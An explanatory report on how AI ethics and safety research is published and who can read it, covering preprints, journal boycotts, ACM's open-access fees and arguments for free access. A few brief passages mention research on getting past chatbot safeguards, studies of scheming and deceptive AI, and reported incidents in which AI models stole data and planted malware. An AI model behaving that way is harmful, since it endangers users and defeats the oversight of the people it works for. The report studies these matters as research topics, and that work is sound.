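# Open-access publication in AI ethics and safety research and its effect on public knowledge

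## What is open publication, and why does it matter for research on AI?

Open publication is the practice of making research findings public promptly and letting anyone read them for free. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), this applies to the conference papers, journal articles and technical reports in which researchers first describe how a system fails, whom it treats unfairly or what harm it could do. Few members of the public read these documents, but the journalists, officials and encyclopedia editors who inform the public about AI rely on them and can use only the ones they can access.

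Open access is a narrower term than open publication. It means that anyone can read a paper online at no charge, usually under a licence that also permits reuse. Some open-access journals charge neither readers nor authors and rely on volunteers or a sponsor. Others are free to readers but charge an article processing charge (APC), which an author, employer or funder pays once the journal has accepted the paper. According to Springer Nature's *Journal pricing FAQs*, the fee covers services including the administration of peer review, copy-editing and hosting. A subscription journal may offer the same option for individual articles, which makes it a "hybrid" journal. An author who declines pays no APC, but only subscribers can then read the article, as the publisher Palgrave tells its authors. Separately, many publishers let authors put a free copy of their own paper on a personal website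 or in a public archive.

Whether a paper is free to read doesn't depend on whether anyone has checked it. The usual check is peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, the large annual conferences matter at least as much as journals. Three of the biggest (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) now run their reviewing on OpenReview.net, a site that lets conferences make reviews public. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey with 2,385 responses, found support among researchers for openness in reviewing. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before peer review, or without it. The archives that host preprints do only basic screening, such as for plagiarism or offensive content, and typically post a paper within days.

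### What stands between a finding and the public

Open access does not help the public learn about findings that companies keep secret, because there is no paper to make free. In *EleutherAI* (2022), members of the open research collective of that name complained that leading work increasingly depends on proprietary models and datasets that industry labs develop "opaquely". Companies may withhold work to keep a commercial advantage or because they fear misuse, as OpenAI did when it delayed the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

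Paywalls charge readers for access, which is hardest on people outside universities, because a university library usually pays for its own staff and students. In *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of computing researchers, a researcher who studies AI governance said that lawmakers often lack the subscriptions that research institutions hold, and that she had even had to pay for her own articles.

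A paper can be public and free but still of no use to the person reading it, mainly because of technical language. A legislator who opens a paper on "adversarial robustness" (how well a model handles inputs designed to cause errors) may not get past the abstract, and one who does has little means of judging whether the experiment supports the claim. Trust is also a problem, because an outsider can seldom tell a sound preprint from a poor one.

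Any of these obstacles can keep a finding from the public, so removing only one has a limited effect. If only specialists can follow a paper, free access to it helps the public mainly through intermediaries. A clear public summary may still mislead readers if a company selected the results it covers.

### Two fields with different habits

This report covers two overlapping fields of research. AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability, privacy, labour and other social effects of AI. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control. A study of why a medical model fails on unusual patients could belong to either field.

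Publishing habits differ across AI ethics and safety research, partly because the researchers come from different disciplines. The researchers who signed the open letter *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* say that evidence on AI and discrimination comes from computer science, the social sciences, law and the humanities. Each discipline has its own journals and its own customs about charging for them. In computing, the Association for Computing Machinery, a learned society and major publisher, moved to full open access only in 2026.

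AI safety research relies more on informal outlets. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and conceded that this method missed a significant part of the field. Safety papers often appear first on arXiv, the main preprint archive for computing, and much of the discussion takes place on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. All of this is free to read, but newcomers don't get the signal of quality that peer review would give them.

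The same review shows how people can misunderstand a field even when its research is public. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worried that people would think AI safety was solely about threats to human existence. Yet the largest group of papers in their sample dealt with "noise and outliers", meaning models that fail on mislabelled or atypical data. Their search favoured such work because it left out the forums where existential risk gets more attention, so the proportions are uncertain, but a large body of ordinary engineering research certainly exists.

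### How machine learning came to expect free papers

Researchers in machine learning have twice organised against a subscription journal. On 8 October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal, made their resignations public in a letter. Jordan (2001) sent it to colleagues under the title *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Unrestricted access to the journal cost institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120.

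The editors argued that fifteen years earlier papers had been hard to circulate, so a commercial publisher and the researchers both wanted the journal to reach as many readers as possible. The internet had since made circulation easy, and the fee now kept readers away. Authors received none of the revenue, and the editors thought authors should get the widest possible readership in return for their work. They wrote that journals should provide access "at a cost that excludes no one". They asked colleagues to submit instead to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), founded the year before, which put every article online free and left copyright with the author.

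Holte (2001), the executive editor of *Machine Learning*, replied in the journal that its articles were already accessible to everyone. The publisher posted each paper free from acceptance until it appeared in print, about six months later, and authors could keep a copy on their own websites permanently. Kluwer (2001), the publisher, added that revenue from established journals paid for starting new ones. The author's-copy route Holte described works when authors use it, but once the free period ends, a reader depends on each author having posted the paper and on being able to find it. JMLR's papers were accessible whether or not their authors posted copies.

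JMLR succeeded as an open-access journal. In *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, Schölkopf (2021) wrote that it had quickly become the new flagship journal, that volunteers still ran it, and that monthly submissions had grown from around 30 in 2013 to well above 100. As outgoing co-editor-in-chief, he was not neutral, but the EleutherAI researchers, who had no stake in the journal, also called the resignations a watershed.

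arXiv did as much to settle the habit. It began in 1991 as a replacement for the preprints that physicists were emailing to one another, and computer scientists took it up in large numbers only later. By 2012 they were submitting more papers than the high-energy physicists for whom such archives had first mattered most. More than 55% of the papers at the 2017 NeurIPS conference were on arXiv, according to *Deep learning, deep change* (2018), a study that used the archive to map AI research. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Huawei were among the most active institutions in its data on deep learning. Companies had a business reason to take part, since openness was thought to attract scientific talent, and a business reason can lapse when the business changes. The archive itself has since left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, and on 1 July 2026 it became an independent nonprofit, as its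 *latest news* page records.

The second revolt came in 2018, after the Nature Publishing Group announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University organised a pledge not to submit to, review for or edit the new journal. He had been executive editor of *Machine Learning* in the 1990s and was one of the forty who resigned. He released the pledge on Saturday 28 April. It had 2,160 signatures by Tuesday morning, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018), and more than 2,500 by 9 May, according to Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018). The signatories rejected both subscriptions and author fees, and said they would welcome new journals that charged neither authors nor readers.

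Some researchers worried more about the influence of the Nature brand than about the price. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, told Times Higher Education that Nature plays an "outsized role" in career decisions in other fields. If that happened in machine learning, young researchers might have to publish behind a paywall even if they objected to it.

The publisher replied that the journal could coexist with arXiv and the free journals, that it encouraged authors to post preprints, and that it would serve readers across disciplines. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that a selective journal with professional editors is expensive to run, and that it was fairer to spread the cost over many readers than to charge a few authors. This argument has some force against APCs, but it doesn't address the model the signatories preferred, in which volunteers do the editing and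 costs are much lower. It also didn't help the publisher's case that its parent company, Springer Nature, was preparing to float on the stock exchange that same week and had told investors in its prospectus that its brands positioned it "to command premium APCs".

Dietterich had said he hoped to prevent an expensive closed-access journal from taking hold in the field, and by that standard the pledge failed. *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched in January 2019 and grew from 119 items that year to 206 in 2025, according to Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* (2026). Its most common topic between 2021 and 2024 was computational drug discovery, which suggests that many of its authors came from outside the community that had signed the pledge. But 25 of its 683 items in those years were about the ethics and social impacts of AI, so some of the research that most concerns the public now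 appears there.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* now offers open access for a fee. Kwon reported in *For a Hefty Fee, Nature Journals Offer Open-Access Publishing* that Nature-branded journals began to offer paid open access in January 2021 at €9,500 an article. The publisher's 2025 price list, *Springer Tarifs APC oct2025* (2025), lists the fee for *Nature Machine Intelligence* as €10,690, or $12,690, while JMLR still charges nothing. A dedicated fund can cover the fee for corresponding authors in most poorer countries, and Springer Nature will review the fund at the end of 2026.

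Whittlestone and Ovadya, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, took the 2018 backlash as a sign of how strong the norm of openness was in AI, just as worries about misuse were leading some researchers to question it. The norm had limits. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, asked how openly various aspects of research should be shared, and respondents favoured encouraging openness over requiring it. People could firmly believe that published papers should be free and still think authors should decide how much to include in them.

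### Why researchers post preprints now

Zhou and colleagues interviewed fifteen people, mostly doctoral students and professors, who work on AI, human-computer interaction or both. Five posted everything they wrote, two had never posted anything, and the rest fell in between. The sample is too small to infer much about the whole field from these counts, but the reasons people gave for posting or not posting are instructive.

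Thirteen of the fifteen said they post preprints for visibility. Conferences release so many papers at once that a paper has a better chance of being noticed if a preprint appears a few weeks earlier, and it starts collecting citations sooner. One doctoral student likened arXiv to insurance, because people will cite somebody else's paper if yours is not there. Nine described posting as the norm, which they had learned from an adviser or collaborators. Careers were also a reason, since a student applying for jobs can show an employer a preprint long before a conference decides whether to accept the paper.

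Another motive was fear of being scooped, or having someone else publish the same idea first. A preprint puts an idea on record with a date. One participant recalled two very similar papers that reached arXiv two days apart, and thought that either team would have lost its claim to novelty by waiting. Seven participants complained about how long peer review took, and eleven about its quality or strictness. The governance researcher had waited almost two years after acceptance for one article to appear online.

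Most of the participants posted preprints to reach other researchers and to protect their own standing, and free access for the public was a by-product. The governance researcher who made the point about lawmakers was one exception. Another was a doctoral student working on AI and law, who found that conferences would not take three-page policy briefs, so he posted his on arXiv and his blog. The third was a participant who wanted her work to be accessible but could not afford an open-access fee.

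Ten of the fifteen also worried about the lack of quality control. A professor with more than thirty years in AI said there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv". She also complained that Google Scholar tends to favour the arXiv version of her papers over the published one, so readers who find her work that way may never learn that it passed peer review.

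## Where is AI ethics and safety research published, and who can read it?

AI ethics researchers have two main conferences of their own. AI safety researchers have no equivalent, and publish through general machine-learning conferences, preprint archives, company websites and online forums. Most of this work is now free to read, and the main exception is articles in hybrid journals. Some of the free outlets charge authors instead of readers.

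### Ethics conferences and journals

The two ethics conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. FAccT (2026) reported that it accepted 325 of a record 985 full submissions for this year's meeting in Montréal. Of the accepted papers, 115 focused mainly on evaluating AI systems and 30 on law and policy. In its call for papers, FAccT invites work on AI safety that looks at people and institutions as well as technology, but it excludes "purely hypothetical concerns", so a researcher with a theory about how future systems might escape human control would probably have to publish it elsewhere.

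Some papers presented at FAccT are "non-archival", meaning that the proceedings contain only an abstract. FAccT offers this option because lawyers and social scientists often need to publish in their own fields' journals. The full version may later appear in a journal that charges readers. FAccT will link to a free copy if the authors choose to supply one.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the 2025 AIES proceedings on its own website. Anyone can read them, but the copyright notice forbids reproduction without permission. They therefore lack the reuse licence that usually comes with open access.

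Readers are most likely to encounter paywalls in journals. Springer Nature publishes several of the main ones, including *AI & Society*, *AI and Ethics* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, all of them hybrid. *Big Data & Society* is free to read but charges authors. *First Monday*, which covers the social effects of the internet, charges neither readers nor authors. In 2024 it published a well-known attack by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres on the ideas behind AI safety.

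### Safety papers at the large conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted AI safety and AI ethics papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three were ethics conferences: FAccT, AIES and the much smaller EAAMO. The other seven, which they call mainstream, were four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL). Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences also grew.

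Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers, based only on their titles and abstracts. The first model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They instructed it to keep doubtful papers as ethics or safety, so that a second stage could remove the mistakes, and it kept 8,374. A second model then scored how central the ethical or safety concern was to each of these papers, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the primary goal. Removing the papers that scored 1 left 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

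Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running samples of papers through a model from a different developer. The two models agreed on 98% of papers at the first stage and 85% at the second. The second figure is weaker evidence, because most papers passed that stage and two models could often agree by chance. One of the researchers also labelled the papers on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size could hardly account for a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

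The definition of safety affects the totals more. Silva and Oduro counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and classified work on the robustness of narrower models as reliability. Much of the work on noise and outliers that dominated Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review would therefore not count as safety. A broader definition would give higher numbers, especially in the early years.

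Mainstream conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers and 97.5% of all papers in the sample, so safety papers are spread roughly in proportion to the size of the conferences. Silva and Oduro take the 97.1% figure as a sign that safety research barely enters the ethics venues, but in 2025 safety papers made up roughly 6% of papers at both the ethics and the mainstream conferences. Ethics research departs more from this pattern, with about a third of its papers at three small conferences.

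The large machine-learning and language-processing conferences all put their papers online for free. A journalist without a subscription can read nearly all the peer-reviewed work on, for example, how attackers get past a chatbot's safeguards.

Research on catastrophic risk is harder to find at these conferences. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Silva and Oduro mainly asked whether safety research addresses racism against Black people, and found that it does not. They also conclude that safety researchers seldom study the catastrophes they warn about, but their sample left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where researchers may publish this work instead.

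### Work outside the conferences

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI ethics and safety research. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018, which gave them 833 and 942 papers. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so they started from the peer-reviewed papers in their 2025 review and added work by 35 prominent safety labs and individual researchers, which they collected by hand. This included preprints from the labs' and researchers' websites, because new safety research often comes out as a preprint or blog post. The safety collection came to 1,780 papers and the ethics collection to 1,775.

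The method finds work that a search of conference proceedings would miss, but its results depend on which labs and researchers are chosen. Someone little known who posts a good result on the Alignment Forum may be left out. Comparing the two collections also can't show which field is larger, because one is a complete record of two conferences and the other is a selection.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model judge how much each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged, meaning that these papers gave the other field little or no attention. Someone who follows only FAccT or only the safety labs will therefore learn little about the other field.

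Company websites are also free to read, though each company decides what to publish there. Preprint archives have recently restricted some kinds of paper. Since October 2025, arXiv has accepted computer science position papers and review articles only after peer review (*AI-Augmented Research*, 2026). SocArXiv, a social science archive, stopped taking most papers about AI for around three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that the moderators needed relief and time to write a policy. Such rules probably affect ethics and policy researchers more than people who run experiments, because many ethics and policy papers are arguments or reviews.

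Nobody appears to have counted what share of AI ethics papers is free to read. The nearest figure comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who failed to get the full text of only 19 of the 3,555 papers they collected. But university researchers can read many paywalled papers, and the collection contained no ethics journals. A proper count would need to include those journals and check each article in hybrid journals separately.

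### How often policy papers cite preprints

Researchers who write about AI policy increasingly cite preprints. In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science, a large database of academic papers, for the words "AI" and "policy". They found about 13,400 papers from the United States, Europe and South Korea published between 2015 and 2024. In all three regions, the share of papers citing at least one arXiv preprint rose from below 5% in 2015 to around 40% in 2024.

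The share of American papers citing an arXiv preprint rose to 31% in 2018 and 50% in 2023, then fell to 38%. The European share rose more gradually to 41% in 2023, then slipped to 38%. In South Korea, no paper in the sample cited an arXiv preprint before 2018, but 41% did by 2021, and the share has changed little since. The Korean sample is small, with only nine papers in 2015, and some of the European and Korean totals differ between parts of the study. Small differences between regions are therefore unreliable.

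Suh and colleagues link the rise to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The yearly figures give this limited support, because the largest jump in the American share came in 2018, before either event, and the share fell in 2020, when the pandemic began. The researchers ran no statistical tests. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its actions, so the search terms may also have caught papers unrelated to government. Such papers cite arXiv heavily, which could inflate the share.

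Even so, other evidence suggests that preprints are unusually important in this area. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) found that, across all fields, nearly one in five articles in long-established journals cited a preprint in 2021, the peak year. The shares for AI policy that year ranged from 31% in Europe to 44% in the United States.

Preprints also reach regulators directly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed AI rules, found that preprints accounted for 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%. Companies, universities and other kinds of commenter cited them at similar rates once comment length was taken into account. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% had later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The rest had not, though some are recent and may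 still do so.

### ACM's move to open access

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes FAccT's proceedings. It used to sell subscriptions to its Digital Library, mostly to universities and companies, and authors could publish without paying. On 1 January 2026 it made all its publications free to read. ACM said it did this because computing researchers supported the change and government rules require free access to publicly funded work. It also said that readers download its open-access articles two to three times as often as its paywalled ones, and that researchers cite them 70% more. The citation figure alone doesn't show that free access caused the difference, since well-funded authors may have been more likely to choose open access.

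Institutions now pay for publishing instead of reading. Under ACM Open, a university pays a yearly fee based on how many papers its researchers published with ACM over the previous three years, and those researchers then pay nothing per paper. Authors whose institutions have not joined must pay an APC unless they qualify for a waiver. About 76% of papers at ACM-sponsored conferences incur no fee, according to FAccT's call for papers. The Web Conference's *ACM APC Policy* makes clear that this is an average across ACM's conferences, so FAccT's share could differ. If FAccT matched the average, around 78 of the 325 papers it accepted this year would incur a fee before any waivers, or fewer if non-archival papers are excluded.

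Real-Time Rendering, a blog for computer graphics specialists, criticised ACM for announcing a transition to "full" open access without mentioning that costs had shifted to authors. Its post *Gold, aka, Sorta, Open Access for ACM’s Digital Library* includes a reply from Scott Delman, ACM's director of publications, who explained that publishing costs ACM about $28 million a year. He said that under subscriptions, the third of institutions that used the library most had published about 85% of the papers but supplied only a third of the income. Once reading was free, the other institutions would have had little reason to keep paying.

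ACM responded by charging more to institutions that publish a lot and less to the rest, and by keeping some features of the library for paying members. Just under 3,100 institutions had joined by the time Delman wrote, and between 300 and 400 had not. He said that Chinese universities had been especially hard to persuade because China has no national open-access rule. He also said that Chinese authors wrote over 30% of ACM's papers in 2024. ACM still needed $7–8 million from APCs in 2026. Delman argued that if ACM waived them for everyone, the paying institutions would gradually cancel.

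Some universities pay far more under ACM Open than before. WPI, a technical university in Massachusetts, puts the cost at about five times its old subscription. *ACM Open Discussion*, by Computing in the Liberal Arts, a group of computing teachers at small colleges, describes the scheme as a significant new burden. A college with up to three papers a year pays the lower of $6,000 and its old subscription, so one that already subscribed pays no more than it did. A college that never subscribed could spend less by paying for each paper, since three conference papers cost at most $1,050 at this year's rates.

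### What one FAccT paper costs

A researcher at a small Canadian nonprofit who is the sole author of a FAccT paper owes $350 if her employer is not part of ACM Open, or $250 if she also belongs to ACM or one of its special interest groups. ACM temporarily subsidises these fees, which have list prices of $1,000 and $700. ACM's *Open Access APC Waivers and Discounts* also sets out reductions by country, which would give the following costs. Where there are two figures, members pay the lower one.

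| Author's situation | Fee in 2026 | At list price |
|---|---|---|
| Corresponding author at a participating institution | $0 | $0 |
| Country with a full waiver | $0 | $0 |
| Lower-middle-income country with a half-price discount | $125 or $175 | $350 or $500 |
| Anywhere else, with no participating institution | $250 or $350 | $700 or $1,000 |

ACM waives the whole fee for authors in the poorest countries and in other countries that have agreements with it through library and research-access organisations. India is on ACM's *List of Lower Middle Income Countries*, so an Indian author whose institution is not in ACM Open pays half.

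The Canadian researcher could apply for a hardship waiver, but FAccT warns that these are rare. ACM's *Policy on Discretionary APC Waivers* says that being a graduate student or an independent consultant "is not itself a demonstration of financial hardship". SIGCHI's *ACM Open Financial Hardship Waivers* describes a more generous programme, run jointly by ACM's special interest groups, that gives priority to people without institutional or grant funding. The corresponding author must be a member, so the applicant has to pay for membership first.

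Authors don't pay the fee if the corresponding author's university has an agreement with ACM, so FAccT tells teams with a co-author at such a university to make that person the corresponding author. The fee therefore mainly affects people who work without university colleagues, such as independent researchers and staff at small charities. Many of them study how AI affects the public, and some would find the fee hard to justify to an employer that gets no credit for academic papers.

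She could also choose the non-archival option and post the full paper on arXiv. ACM would publish only her abstract, so she would probably not have to pay the APC, and anyone could still read the paper. But she would not have a full paper in the proceedings, which matters if she later applies for an academic job.

Authors also have costs beyond the APC. At least one author of each paper must register for the conference and present the work, in person if possible. FAccT offers travel grants but pays them after the trip, so researchers must first cover the cost themselves. Flying to Montréal and staying for several days will probably cost more than this year's APC.

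### Has the barrier moved from readers to authors?

At FAccT, part of the cost of publication has moved from readers to authors. Before 2026, an author with no university affiliation could publish there without paying an article processing charge (APC), but readers without a subscription could run into a paywall. Papers are now free to read, and that same author may owe several hundred dollars. Many papers were already available as preprints, so readers have gained less than the policy change suggests, but they no longer have to search for a free copy or wonder whether it matches the final version.

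The exchange still looks good for the public at this year's prices. One payment of $350 makes a paper permanently free to everyone, whereas readers without access are shut out for as long as a paywall lasts. The fee would do harm if it stopped people from submitting papers, but unsubmitted papers are hard to count. A drop in submissions from nonprofits and independent researchers would be a warning sign, but FAccT's published figures do not break submissions down by type of employer. The record total for 2026 shows only that the fee did not deter authors in general.

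Authors may also have to pay to publish at conferences without an APC, since these conferences still need to recover their costs. SOUPS, a conference on privacy and security, moved to open access in 2014, and its registration fees rose by 86% between 2013 and 2019, according to a 2020 post excerpted in infoDOCKET's *ACM, SIGCHI, and the Economics of Open Access Publishing*. In 2026, the language-processing conference EACL charged presenting authors a fee on top of registration, as its parent association, ACL, explains on the registration page.

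ACM (2025) said it would charge the full list price in 2027, which would nearly triple the fee for the Canadian researcher. FAccT (2026), in its August guide for next year's authors, left open whether there would be another subsidy. Delman expects more institutions to join ACM Open. In *Rethinking the model for sustainable open access*, he thought it could cover 80 to 85% of articles within three years, but he doubted it would ever cover all of them.

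## What are the arguments for making this research free to read?

People who want AI ethics and safety research to be free to read give at least five reasons. Some of these support removing paywalls from existing papers, while others support publishing findings that a company would otherwise keep to itself. Most papers in these fields are already free, so removing paywalls alone would change less than also publishing those findings.

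### People at risk are entitled to the evidence

AI systems can harm people who never chose to use them, as when a screening program wrongly rejects a job applicant. People can't object to a risk or protect themselves from it if they don't know about it. Whoever creates the risk therefore owes them the evidence.

This argument has some support in international human rights law. In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets the treaty right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The committee wrote that everyone should have access to information about the risks and benefits of technology, and that in controversial cases the risks should be made public so that society can decide whether to accept them. The comment addresses governments, so it doesn't directly oblige companies to publish anything. But the committee asks governments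 to ensure that contracts restricting what researchers may publish are reasonable and consistent with the public interest.

The best objection is that people can be entitled to know about a risk without being entitled to the research behind it. A patient learns more about a drug's side effects from a leaflet than from a trial report. An AI company could likewise publish a plain summary of what its model does wrong and keep the research itself private.

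But the company would choose what went into the summary. A commentary in Fortune (2026) discussed two incidents, undetected at the time, in which AI models stole data and planted malware. It pointed out that the companies building the most powerful models also decide which failures matter and what the public should know, and that nothing guarantees they will disclose the next incident. Most people may only need the summary, but someone independent has to be able to compare it with the evidence.

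The UN committee accepts restrictions on this entitlement if they are set out in law, promote the general welfare and are no stricter than necessary. A government might meet that test when it withholds details that would help an attacker, but it would struggle to justify hiding the fact that a model discriminates.

According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball have argued that society can't deliberate about regulation if the public, and even many experts, lack basic information. This argument supports both removing paywalls and publishing private findings. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society, reported in 2026 that the public had more information than ever about how people use AI, but still didn't know how common harms and serious incidents were. Removing paywalls wouldn't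 supply those figures, so publishing private findings matters more.

### More readers find more mistakes

Authors miss errors in their own work, and those who work for the company whose product they are testing have a reason to present the results favourably. Readers with no stake in the product are more likely to notice errors and bias. Making papers free to read lets more of these readers see them, which should make the research more reliable.

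In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that outside readers might help safety research more than other AI research. A team that overrates its system's abilities finds out when the system fails at a task, but it may get no such correction if it overrates the system's safety, so groupthink about safety can last longer.

Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at universities or the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, provided an example of what outsiders can find. In *Safetywashing* (2024), they asked whether the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that developers present as measures of safety measure anything separate from general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests into a single capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on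 each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

Scores on two popular tests of how well a model's answers suit human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general ability. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" tests were about as closely tied to general ability as another ability test would be. This is partly because people prefer capable assistants, and the result doesn't apply to every safety benchmark. But a company could train a larger model, get a better score and advertise it as progress on safety. A reader who saw only the company's announcement would have no way of knowing that the better score might reflect greater general ability.

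One objection is that the people who can find such flaws mostly work at universities and have access already. Another is that few people can test a paper's claims about a closed model, even if everyone can read the paper for free. *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety (2025), noted that safety evaluators benefit from seeing a model's logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next word), which a developer may not reveal.

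The argument therefore only modestly supports removing paywalls. The extra readers may still notice things that specialists don't. For example, a teacher reading a study of automated marking might see that it leaves out how schools use the marks.

The case for publishing private findings is stronger, because outsiders can't check them at all. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 generative AI papers that included work by five leading companies. The researchers warned that companies were giving low priority to problems in deployed systems and keeping more of their findings private. Because the researchers could judge those priorities only from published papers, they couldn't distinguish a company that had studied a problem without publishing from one that had ignored it.

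### The public has already paid

The best-known argument for open access is that taxpayers fund much academic research and shouldn't have to pay again to read the results. A UN committee also says that findings from state-funded research should be accessible to the public.

In 2011, the librarian Rick Anderson objected in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that the public had paid for the research but not for the article. Turning results into a publishable paper costs extra, and subscribers had usually covered that cost. If funders pay instead, they have less to spend on research. Anderson estimated that two large medical funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, together spent about $35 million a year on publication. He argued that advocates should admit this trade-off, though he didn't say it was a bad use of the money.

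A reader replied that the NIH's share, $30 million, was 0.15% of what it spent on research grants in 2005, or enough to add about 70 grants to the existing 47,345. Anderson answered that the Wellcome Trust expected open access to cost it 1% to 2% of its research budget, which is also a small share.

Peter Suber, an advocate of open access, had already addressed the objection in *The taxpayer argument for open access* (SPARC Open Access Newsletter, 2003). He conceded that grants and subscriptions pay for different things, but argued that most of an article's value lies in the research and writing, which taxpayers have funded, so the smaller costs of publishing shouldn't determine who can read it. He also thought the taxpayer argument worked better for free archives than for journals, because an archive costs very little to run.

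A funder can require a free copy of a paper without paying a journal for it. This suits AI research well, since many authors post their papers on arXiv anyway. One of Anderson's readers complained that free copies of accepted papers still benefit from peer review that a publisher organised. This objection is weaker in machine learning, where conferences whose papers are free to read do much of the reviewing.

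Taken literally, the taxpayer argument supports free access only for the taxpayers who funded the research. In 2001 Canada made 15 government-backed journals free to Canadians and charged everyone else. Suber answered that it usually costs less to let everyone in than to keep foreigners out. He admitted that if foreign subscriptions covered the cost of the barrier, the taxpayer argument would give no reason to remove it. This gap is serious for AI research because a system built in one country may harm people in another.

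The argument also doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself. Vandenbark (2012), in *Who can and should have access to research?*, extended it to work funded by charities, which includes research that philanthropists support. He wanted the public to have complete and prompt access to results, "good or bad". So for publicly or charitably funded projects, the argument supports both removing paywalls and publishing results that researchers might prefer to withhold. Harnad (2003), who favoured free access, warned in *Public Access vs. Public Domain* that the argument was persuasive for health research but didn't generalise, and could leave people thinking that only health research needed to be free.

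### Paywalls shut out people who could use the research

Research on how software that flags benefit claims for fraud goes wrong would be useful to a city official deciding whether to buy it, a local reporter covering the decision, or a charity worker helping people who lose their benefits. These readers rarely have journal subscriptions through work. Letting one more person read an online paper costs almost nothing, so a paywall keeps them out without saving anyone much money.

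The UN committee also describes the excessive price of some scientific publications as an obstacle for researchers on low incomes, especially in developing countries. Libraries don't solve this problem. Suber wrote in 2003 that most public libraries lacked a good range of research journals and that many university libraries were cutting back access for visitors.

One objection is that such readers wouldn't gain much. Suber himself accepted that most people don't need to read medical journals and wouldn't understand them, and he thought open access was mainly useful for speeding up research. Machine learning papers are no easier to understand. But the people in these examples have a professional reason to read the research, or can ask someone to explain it. Evidence is needed to show how often they do so.

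The remaining paywalls still matter, even though there are few of them, because they are mostly in hybrid journals. An official is more likely to need an article on social effects from one of those journals than a conference paper on training methods.

This argument supports only removing paywalls, and author fees may offset part of the gain from doing so. It gives a company no reason to release a finding it has never written up.

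### Safety methods help only the developers who have them

An unsafe AI system can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. A method for making systems safer protects nobody if the developer of the dangerous system doesn't know about it. Developers should therefore publish their safety methods, even though rivals will benefit.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent for sharing safety research. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States gained from its rival's safety, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that Boeing and Airbus compete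 but share information on aviation safety, and holds that some advances in AI safety likewise offer little competitive advantage.

Companies may not agree that the advantage is small. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on an AI safety forum, cites interviews in which people in the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a competitive edge. The post suggests that AI companies could have similar motives, such as wanting a reputation as the only safe developer. It acknowledges that this is partly speculation and that much safety work probably goes unpublished because writing it up takes time. A commercial motive explains why a company might withhold research, but it doesn't show that withholding it is good for the public. Other teams may repeat the same work, or release a model that the unpublished method would have made safer.

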